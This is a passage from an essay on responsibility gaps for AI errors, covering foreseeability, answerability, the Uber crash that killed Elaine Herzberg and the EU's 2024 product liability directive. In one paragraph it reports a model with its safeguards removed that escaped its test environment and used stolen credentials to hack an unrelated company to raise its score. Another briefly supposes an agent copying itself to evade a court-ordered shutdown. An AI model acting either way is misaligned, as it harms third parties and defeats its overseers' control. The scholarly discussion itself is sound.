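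They were answering Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, who argued that tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice often conflicts with the requirement of foresight. In one of his cases, a 15-year-old called Jeff deliberately makes himself rude and inconsiderate to attract girls. Many years later, now a manager, he lays off employees cruelly and without a thought. He seems responsible for this, but no teenager could have foreseen it. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it depends on how one describes the outcome:

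- Jeff fires those particular employees on that day in that manner.
- Jeff fires some employees somewhere in a despicable manner.
- Jeff treats some people poorly because of his character.

The boy could not have foreseen the first, but he could have foreseen the third, and they think that is enough.

If they are right, the lender meets the knowledge condition too, because it had better evidence that it would wrongly refuse some people than Dan had that he would hit someone. In *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, Miller argues for a stricter rule, under which a person must actually have foreseen that kind of harm. But the lender did foresee it, because it had the 92% test result.

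The description of a foreseen error can't be too broad, since every new parent can foresee that her child will one day hurt somebody. A sensible test is whether the description would have given the person a reason to act differently. Knowing the error rate helps a lender decide whether to use the model and whom to review by hand. Knowing that the model often misjudges people who have just moved and changed jobs would help much more, but inscrutability can prevent the lender from learning this. Inscrutability can therefore make the lender's foresight less specific, but it doesn't remove it.

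Foreseeing a harm isn't enough for blame, though. On Miller's rule, someone who lacked the necessary control or awareness at the time is to blame only if the harm also resulted from something earlier for which she is to blame. In one of his examples, a doctor chooses not to look at a patient's records, then gives him medicine to which he is fatally allergic. The doctor is to blame for the death because he is to blame for ignoring the records. In a case Miller takes from Holly Smith, a secretary reads a spy novel instead of surveying her colleagues' blood types for a school project by her boss's daughter. A colleague then bleeds to death because nobody knows his blood type. The secretary did something wrong but couldn't have foreseen the result. The lender, by contrast, foresaw wrongful refusals but may have done nothing wrong by using the model.

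A drug with a known rare side effect is similar. Suppose it causes liver failure in one patient in 50,000, and nobody can predict which one. If the trials were sound, the warnings clear and the benefits much larger than the harm, few people would blame the manufacturer for a particular death. The manufacturer is excused because it took proper care, not because it couldn't predict which patient would be harmed. It would have been just as ignorant if it had skipped the trials, and then people would blame it. But a patient takes the drug for her own benefit, while a refused borrower is harmed by a method that mainly benefits others. That may be a better reason to compensate the borrower without proof of fault than to blame anyone.

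A trained dog resembles a machine learning model in some ways. Its owner shaped its behaviour by reward, but can't see into its mind or predict a particular bite. When it bites someone, people ask whether it had snapped before and whether it was on a lead. A lender can also look for warning signs in its model and limit what the model may decide alone.

If a manager checks a new loan officer's references and supervises her properly, and she then carelessly refuses a good borrower, the officer is at fault. When a model does her job, there is no officer to blame. This may be why a model's error looks like a gap in responsibility and a drug's side effect doesn't. Until recently, a person always made the decision to refuse a loan, whereas nobody expects to find a person who decided that a particular patient's liver would fail.

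### The error that is hardest to assign

The argument is weak for most faults that affect a group, like the one alleged against Earnest, and for bad objectives, like the hospital algorithm's. In both cases, someone can usually foresee a fairly specific harm and act differently. There might still be no one responsible for a bias that a careful search failed to find.

Single wrong predictions are better candidates for errors that no one is responsible for, but many of them can be explained too. If a clerk mistyped a loan applicant's income, the clerk made the error. If every good model would have refused her, the lender can at least say that the available evidence counted against her. The best candidate is a wrong prediction near the cutoff, made by a carefully built and tested model, that a different random seed would have reversed.

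The developer did have control in one sense, because typing a different seed would have got the woman her loan. Naumov and Tao discuss a similar case, in which Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks. He could have picked the other straw, but it seems absurd to blame him when he couldn't tell them apart. So under Naumov and Tao's definition, the responsibility of people who lack information also depends on whether they knew how to prevent the outcome. Like Bob, the developer didn't know how, because she couldn't tell which seeds would get the woman her loan.

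A different seed would probably also have led the lender to wrongly refuse somebody else. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* makes a related point about its factories, one of which could have saved the fish in a particular lake by dumping its pollutant in another. Control can therefore depend, as foresight does, on how we describe the outcome. By choosing the seed, the developer controlled whether the lender refused this woman, but couldn't foresee that effect. The developer could foresee that the lender would wrongly refuse some people, but no choice of seed would have prevented that. Her choice of seed doesn't meet both the control and foresight conditions under either description.

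This argument is better than one that relies on ignorance alone, but it accounts only for the seed. The developer and the lender also chose how to handle cases where good models disagree. Suppose the developer trains ten models and the lender sends an applicant to a loan officer whenever they don't all agree. The more a refusal depends on the seed, the more likely this check is to catch it. If half of all comparable models would refuse the woman, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If 97% would refuse her, the chance is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the check would probably miss her. But her refusal would then hardly be arbitrary, since nearly every good model would have made it.

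This leaves a fairly small group of errors, made up of those where the seed mattered only slightly and those where training more than one model would cost too much, as it might with a large neural network. Berber and Srećković consider treating such harms like damage from freak weather. They find this unacceptable because the stakes are high and it would mean giving up on assigning responsibility. These are reasons to want someone to be responsible, but they don't show that anyone is.

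Fischer and Tognazzini suggest that someone who inadvertently offends another person may be responsible without being blameworthy. Similarly, even if neither the developer nor the lender is to blame, the woman might reasonably demand that they account for how they built and used the model, without accusing them of anything.

### A theorem about people and machines in a loop

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that gaps become unavoidable when AI agents are independent enough. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and require four things:

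- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability she could have assigned to that type of outcome, given what she did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The main result follows from the foreseeability bound and completeness, and both are doubtful. Suppose a man alone in his car knowingly takes a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian, and kills one. The bound limits his share of the responsibility to 1%, so completeness requires somebody else to bear the other 99%. Most people would put all the blame on him, because he knew about the risk and had no good reason to take it.

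Completeness rules out from the start any harm that is nobody's fault, such as the loss of the first Mars vehicle. It also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, although two people who plan a robbery together don't each get half the blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, but under that rule each defendant can be liable for the whole harm.

Given these requirements, the proof is short. It concerns loops in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. Each agent gets a score that multiplies how far it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest score in a loop of n participants, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that none of them can assign the loop's outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. So:

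sum of the shares ≤ n(1 − Λ)

The shares of responsibility must sum to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.667. In an invented trading system with a Λ of 0.621, the shares could total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is more than enough. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can total at most 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

Some of the consequences are strange. The limit rises to 0.9 in a loop of ten, so adding participants makes responsibility easier to assign, the opposite of the problem of many hands. AI agents can also hold shares of responsibility. In an invented hospital system, the loop consists of one physician and two models, with a score of 0.175. The physician's share can't exceed 0.825, so the models must bear at least 0.175, yet Tibebu and Shemtaga consider this arrangement legitimate.

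They conclude that responsibility can always be fully assigned in systems without such loops, which would include the lender's model. But under the bound, if the developer and the lender each expect 8% of decisions to be wrong, together they can bear at most 16% of the responsibility for a wrong one. The proof that responsibility can be fully assigned avoids this problem by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for most rare harms.

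The theorem therefore gives little independent support to the claim that autonomy creates gaps. Its bound assumes something close to Matthias's view of statistical foresight, because it treats a small known risk as a small amount of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and confirmed that the formulas were consistent with one another, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the formulas describe any real system.

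### Four things that can be missing

People who say that nobody is responsible may mean different things. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, one about knowledge and the other about control. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes the gaps by the kind of responsibility that is lost. The first three columns of the table below summarise that account, and the last applies it to the three properties.

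| Gap | What is missing | Example | Properties that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | All three |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to others | A doctor who can't explain her diagnosis to a patient | Inscrutability and arbitrariness |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI | Inscrutability and arbitrariness, but also outsourcing and secrecy |
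| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | None directly |

The responsibility gap Matthias described concerns culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations already produced this gap before learning machines did, because many people contributed to each outcome. AI adds more participants and makes it harder for each of them to foresee and control the outcome. In their example of automated driving, a crash might involve the driver, the car's manufacturer, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

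Self-programming alone doesn't prevent an explanation. Training may produce a decision tree with three questions, which a loan officer can read out to an applicant. Arbitrariness can prevent an explanation even when the model is readable. In the earlier model with two weights, an engineer could tell a refused applicant how much her job counted, but could only point to the seed to explain why it didn't count for more.

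When a parole board uses a model, the same failures leave the public without an explanation. But a public accountability gap also arises when a board buys a readable rule from a company that keeps the rule secret, and the board could close that gap by changing the contract.

None of the properties stops an engineer from recognising her duties or acting on them. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less reason they will have to prevent harm. A developer who believes nobody could blame her for an error caused by the seed has one less reason to train a second model that might reveal it.

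## Replies that find someone to answer, or deny that anyone must

Few of Matthias's critics accept that nobody is responsible when a careful developer's model errs because of an unlucky random seed. Some argue that somebody was at fault. Others argue that people can be answerable for a harm without having been at fault, and a few think that having nobody to blame is harmless or even useful.

### Tracing an error through people's choices

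In an October 2026 article in PNAS, Hilbert argues that every output of an AI system results from the intentions of particular people. He sorts those intentions into five layers. The last column of the table applies them to the refused loan.

| Layer | What people decide | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What training should optimise | The developer chose to minimise the gap between predicted and actual defaults |
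| Training | The data and the design of the model | The developer chose the records of past borrowers, and the seed |
| Deployment | Where to use the model, and with what safeguards | The lender set the 20% cutoff and let the software refuse people without review |
| Use | What to ask of the system | The lender ran the model on the woman's file |
| Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | The lender looked into her complaint |

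On this view, nobody has to have intended the harmful output. Hilbert grades each person's responsibility by how specific her intention was and what she knew or should have known. He borrows a scale from criminal law that runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. If a die can land only one way, its maker knows what it will show, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. Suppose some harm followed whenever the same number came up five times in a row. The maker couldn't tell when that would happen, but could work out how often and print a warning. More of the responsibility would then fall on whoever kept rolling. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five sixes. For five of any number, it is about 0.08%.)

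In this comparison, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides, weighted by a process its developers chose. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The company can't predict which of them a conversation will harm, but it can foresee that some are at risk.

Hilbert treats unexpected behaviour in the same way. In one of his cases, an operator switched off a model's safety controls to measure its raw hacking ability. To get a higher score, the model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to do this, but people had chosen the score as its goal and removed the safeguards. Hilbert thinks such behaviour deepens their responsibility for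 the goal they chose.

In the refused loan, too, every layer can be traced to a person. That isn't enough to establish fault, because the same is true of a properly tested drug with a rare, known side effect. Under Hilbert's scheme, fault also depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The developer and the lender could have trained ten models and sent the applicant to a loan officer if the models disagreed. If this would have cost little and they didn't do it, they were negligent.

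But if they did run the check and it missed her, none of the four grades fits, unless somebody was careless in another way. The civil-law version of the scale adds strict liability, a step below negligence that requires no fault. So for errors that happen despite reasonable care, Hilbert's argument gives a reason to make somebody pay compensation, but not a reason to blame anyone. That may be all he needs, because he mainly wants to help courts that have begun to hold AI companies liable.

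### Medical costs as a measure of need

His method works much better on the American health-risk algorithm that used patients' past costs to assess who needed extra care. Hilbert describes it as typical of tools that affect about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had the patients' scores, costs and medical records, so they could compare people with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra-care programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

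Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a developer who tested only how well the model predicted costs would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and health, the bias fell by 84%.

None of the three properties prevented this investigation. The researchers didn't need to read the model's parameters, and because the bias came from the target, retraining with another seed would presumably not have removed it.

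It is less clear whether the person who picked costs as the target deserved blame. Cost figures are easy to get and insurers care about them, and Hilbert finds no malice in the choice. But unequal access to health care was well documented long before 2019, so a developer who equated spending with need should probably have checked whether the two matched. Anyone who has made the same choice since then has much less excuse.

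### When "statistical error" is an excuse

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that software makers could avoid this sort of question by calling their mistakes "bugs" and treating bugs as inevitable, "natural hazards of any substantial system". Some bugs are inevitable, but the word also covered mistakes that more care would have prevented. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the warning to machine learning, where developers can excuse a harmful output as a misclassification, a statistical error or the result of randomness.

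They concede that this excuse is more plausible than the old one. Even the best models make mistakes, and a model with 100% accuracy has usually just memorised its training data. But developers can use the excuse for almost any error. Suppose they promise that a system for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time. If it is, they can call every mistake expected, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug.

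People can check the second claim. Among 1,000 patients, the developers should expect about 60 mistakes, and chance alone will rarely move the total by more than 15 or so. If the clinic counts 90, something has gone wrong, and somebody ought to find it. The first claim is harder to test. Even a total of exactly 60 doesn't show that each mistake was unavoidable, because a batch of mislabelled photographs might have caused ten of them.

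The errors people accept as unavoidable also change. Cooper and colleagues point out that with better debugging tools, a bug once seen as inevitable can come to be seen as sloppy work. The same is happening with errors that depend on the seed. A developer who had never heard of the problem could once sincerely attribute the woman's refusal to statistics. Now that researchers have published ways to measure disagreement between models, a developer who uses decision trees can easily find out which applicants it affects. The warning therefore counts against developers who don't check, but it doesn't show that the excuse is false when it comes from one who did.

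### Answering for an accident

Bernard Williams, like Nagel, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most philosophers wouldn't call the driver morally responsible for the death. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the driver is responsible in one sense, because the parents may demand that he answer for what happened and he owes them a reply.

Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

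- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions, so the lorry driver meets both conditions even though he took every precaution. Kiener calls this strict answerability, because it doesn't depend on fault. Unlike strict liability, it lets the driver avoid blame by showing that he took care. His answer can be as short as telling the parents that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

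The argument for this starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and can't, that same reason now counts in favour of the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver had reason to avoid hurting the child, and having failed, he should do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents. If he told them that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would insult them. Kiener argues that his view best explains why this would be an insult, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone could reply that a decent driver would offer an explanation even if the parents had no right to demand one.

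With AI, a great many people meet the conditions. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds a car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for clear conditions. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because both things happen at once. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, and so must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed to it. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The difficulty is then practical, since the victims can't question everybody and singling out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that people can help by volunteering to answer, which lets others hold them to account without injustice.

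The developer and the lender both contributed to the woman's refusal, but it is less clear that they meet the second condition. Creel and Hellman hold that private lenders owe applicants no general duty to judge them well. If so, the lender had no obligation to guard against wrongful refusals, and Kiener's test doesn't make it answerable for this one. A parole board clearly does have such an obligation. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks that normally come with it, but Creel and Hellman would dispute this.

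### Parents and engineers

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) also accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but argues that engineers must take responsibility anyway. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

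Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which occurs when nobody can say exactly where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents shaped the child, but the child acts independently. Similarly, engineers choose a model's data and objective and decide when its training is finished, so their choices can't be fully separated from what it does. When it harms someone, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do: apologise, help to repair the damage, explain what they can and change the system.

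This has the advantage of relying on duties people already recognise. But in Goetze's account, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, as parenthood usually is. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the refused applicant more than a colleague who did the same work just for the salary. That seems wrong, and Kiener's view avoids this result by deriving the obligation from what people do rather than how much it means to them.

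### Instructions written in advance

AI agents that act all day on someone's behalf make the question harder, because nobody approves each action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she checked every one, she might as well do the work herself. So she writes down beforehand what the agent should aim for, what it may not do and when it must ask her. Afterwards, she reads its records and revises the instructions.

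Suppose the agent declines so many meetings over several weeks that a student gets no supervision, though each refusal looks trivial. Baum and colleagues hold that the research leader must answer to the student, even if her instructions were sensible and she read the records carefully. If the software failed to follow her instructions, its provider must answer too.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view, arguing that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which she lacks when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that kind. Fischer and Tognazzini similarly trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to the party. But the research leader used her earlier opportunity properly, unlike the drunk driver,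 who wasted his. Baum and colleagues therefore ask only for an answer from her and reserve blame for cases where the answer reveals a fault.

They admit that written instructions and records can give only the appearance of control when nobody reads them. They also think people shouldn't deploy a high-risk agent they can't oversee properly. Their account covers one person supervising her own agents, and they leave its extension to institutions, such as the lender, for later work.

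### A new name for the gap?

One objection is that this changes the subject. The original worry was that nobody deserved blame, and that remains true if the developer only owes the woman an answer. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if something people need is missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but no one calls that a responsibility gap. Once the people involved have answered for a harm, he sees no further need for blame, unless their answers show that one of them was at fault.

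This is a good reply for errors that really were nobody's fault. Goetze lists two main purposes of blame: telling a wrongdoer that she behaved badly and getting her to do better. Neither purpose applies to a developer who did nothing wrong.

The content of the answer is a bigger problem. The lorry driver can tell the parents everything that matters about how the accident happened, but the developer still can't explain the applicant's 24%. Kiener doesn't think answerability requires a detailed explanation, and Baum and colleagues add that people keep their right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how an agent reached its decision. So the woman would have someone to question and perhaps an apology, but she wouldn't know why she was refused.

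### Should anyone mind the gap?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whatever she does, she fails someone with a strong claim on her. In Danaher's account, people cope with such choices by telling themselves the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to a colleague only moves the burden, whereas a machine wouldn't feel it. But the doctor is relieved only if nobody then holds her responsible for the machine's choice, and that requires a responsibility gap.

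The best reply is that somebody still has to decide how the machine ranks patients, for example by their chance of survival or by the years of life they would gain, which is the same tragic choice made earlier and for many more patients. A lottery would relieve the doctor without hiding a ranking. The argument also doesn't extend to the refused loan, where no other applicant had a competing claim and the woman bore the harm while the lender got the relief. But people can still be compensated even if we accept a moral gap. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell points out that Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability.

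Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to specify when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. An error that depends on the random seed and survives a careful check partly answers the first challenge, but it also shows that true gaps may be rare. The usual answer to the second is that people who can't be blamed will grow careless. But a lender that must pay for its errors has a reason to prevent them whether or not anyone blames it. This weakens the case for blame, though payment gives the applicant no explanation of what happened.

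Others deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Tigard says such a gap seems to force people either to use fewer autonomous machines or to rewrite moral and legal norms in a hurry. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Whether this is persuasive depends partly on whether being responsible comes before the practice of holding people responsible or the practice comes first, a question Oimann and Tollon (2024) think the debate neglects. If people are responsible because of facts about their control and knowledge, changing the practice can't make an innocent developer responsible. If responsibility depends on the practice itself, perhaps it can, though a flexible practice can also lead people to hold the wrong person responsible.

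*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. This probably covers most real cases. But a woman might lend her own money, train her own model, test it as carefully as anyone could, and still mistakenly refuse a borrower whom the model would have approved if trained with a different random seed. She acted alone, so neither problem arises, and it still isn't clear that she did anything wrong.

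### Suing the software

A last option is to hold the machine responsible. Goetze compares this to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Developers can retrain a model that has caused harm, but this is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person, because the model doesn't understand that it has done wrong.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, set that question aside and ask what would be useful. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's funds or shut it down, though they acknowledge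 that the agent might copy itself and carry on under a new identity.

This could help victims when no owner can be found. It would not help the refused applicant, because the lender's model owns nothing and everyone knows who runs it. If a court shut the model down, the lender would bear the loss.

### The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to take over if the system failed.

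The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched back and forth. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

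The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

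Hilbert's layers fit this case well. The classifier's mistakes may have been hard to explain, but people had chosen the delay, the discarding of earlier positions and the single operator, and investigators could identify each choice. On Kiener's view, Uber's engineers and managers owed Herzberg's family an answer as much as Vasquez did. The criminal case singled out only Vasquez, which is the injustice Kiener warns about.

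The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had only limited control over fails, and this protects the system and the company behind it. Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she could have watched the road and had agreed to do so. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and as Baum and colleagues note, they become less vigilant over time, which Uber could have foreseen and planned for.

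A lender could create a moral crumple zone by following the advice to send doubtful cases to a loan officer. If she gets 240 cases in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. Her name would be on every refusal, including those she had no real chance to get right.

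## How the law assigns liability for errors that cannot be explained

A court hearing the refused applicant's case has to decide whether somebody owes her money. It can do that without deciding whether anyone deserves blame, because the law can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault. But she still has to bring a kind of claim that the law recognises, and courts developed most of those claims to deal with people who had reasons for what they did, or with products that broke.

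### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. Product liability is usually strict, so the claimant has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

| Element | What it means for the refused loan | Properties that get in the way |
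|---|---|---|
| Duty | The lender owed her some care in assessing her | None, but lenders generally have no duty to lend to reliable people |
| Fault | The developer or lender should have done something differently | All three |
| Defect | The model was worse than people may expect, and not just wrong about her | Inscrutability and arbitrariness |
| Causation | The fault or defect led to the 24% | Inscrutability and arbitrariness |
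| Damage | She paid more to borrow elsewhere, or went without | None |

Causation is hard to prove because the claimant has to connect the refusal to somebody's fault, even though everyone agrees that the model's output led to it. Suppose the developer carelessly left mislabelled records in the training data. The claimant's experts train 100 models on those records and 100 on corrected ones, using different random seeds. Of the models trained on the mislabelled records, 35 refuse her, compared with 30 of those trained on the corrected ones.

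A model trained on correct records would probably have approved her, since 70 out of 100 did. But the bad records probably weren't the reason for her refusal, because they account for only 5 of the 35 refusals, or about 14%. So it matters whether we ask if correct records would probably have led to approval or if the bad records probably caused the refusal. With an exploding bottle, both questions would normally get the same answer. They get different answers here because the seed has a much larger effect than the developer's carelessness. American officials ask something like the second question when they compensate people for radiation exposure. Hilbert describes that programme as paying once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

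### Tests made for people

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, an early account of these problems, Bathaee (2018) argued that the tests for intent and causation, two of the most common in American law, may not work for black-box models. Lawyers can find out what a person intended or expected by cross-examining her and reading her emails, but they can't do this with a model, and its makers may not have known what it would do.

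Some claims, such as market manipulation, require the defendant to have intended a particular effect. Others depend on the defendant's reasons. Bathaee imagines a software company that uses AI to remove poorly performing features from a product, and the AI removes a feature that a competitor relies on. Even with evidence that the company wanted to hurt the competitor, nobody can tell whether the AI removed the feature for that reason or because the feature slowed the product down.

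Courts also use intent to limit which claims can succeed. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone challenging a neutral-looking government policy as racially discriminatory under the US Constitution has had to show discriminatory intent, not just unequal effects. Bathaee points out that a judge who follows a biased sentencing model may have no such intent, and the model has no intentions.

Bathaee is less convincing about causation. Courts usually hold people liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and he argues that if even a model's creator can't foresee its effects, a reasonable person can't either. But negligence law, like ordinary blame, generally requires people to foresee only the kind of harm, and the lender could foresee wrongful refusals. His argument is stronger when a model does something that nobody thought to test for.

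He proposes a sliding scale. If a model only advises the person who makes the final decision, the usual tests should mostly work. If the model acts on its own, liability should depend on how transparent it was and how carefully people tested, limited and monitored it, much as an employer can be liable for hiring or supervising someone carelessly. Strict liability may be appropriate in the most dangerous settings. Under this scheme, the refused applicant could argue that the lender was negligent to let software reject people without review. Her experts would need the version of the model that refused her, so a lender that retrains its model monthly should keep the old versions.

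### Europe makes the company explain

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. The recitals (explanations placed before the articles) in the directive's final draft add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

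An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing, and it can require the company to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. According to the recitals, the company may even have to compile new documents.

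If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

Even full disclosure may not be enough to explain what a model did. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume whichever she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

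These rules deal with inscrutability quite well, since a company can no longer win simply because nobody understands its model. They also leave little room for a company to use self-programming as an excuse. According to the recitals, if a company builds a product that can come to act in ways nobody expected, the company is still liable when those actions hurt someone. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, so the companies have to sort out the problem of many hands.

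A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on sale or still under the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a developer can't escape liability just because it has never heard of predictive multiplicity. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

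### An accurate model that misses a cancer

Suppose an app that checks photographs for skin cancer is right 94% of the time, and no app on the market does better. The app classifies a woman's melanoma as harmless, so she delays treatment and becomes seriously ill. Experts later find that half of all equally accurate models would have detected the cancer.

Her illness is damage that the European Union's directive covers, and she can probably show that the app's answer caused the delay. It is less clear that the app was defective. The public can hardly expect an app never to miss a cancer, and the directive states that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. An equally good model that happens to be right about her is even weaker evidence of a defect. The presumptions don't help much either, because they make up for missing evidence, and here everyone may agree on the evidence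 but still disagree about whether one unlucky mistake by a good product is a defect.

She could still argue that a cancer-detection app, like a smoke alarm, is meant to prevent damage. Courts have to take into account any failure of such a product to do so. A better argument may be that users are entitled to expect the app to recommend a doctor's visit when comparable models disagree. The defect would then be the lack of a safeguard that somebody could have added, rather than the missed cancer.

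No court has ruled on this under the directive, which applies only to products that companies first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products.

Member states have until December 9 to adopt national laws implementing the directive. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more had draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament held its first reading of a bill on March 4, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and was still considering it at the time of Reed Smith's count.

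By late November, Slovakia had also finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Bulgaria's draft law would apply the new rules retroactively if parliament passes it late.

### Who pays for a refused loan?

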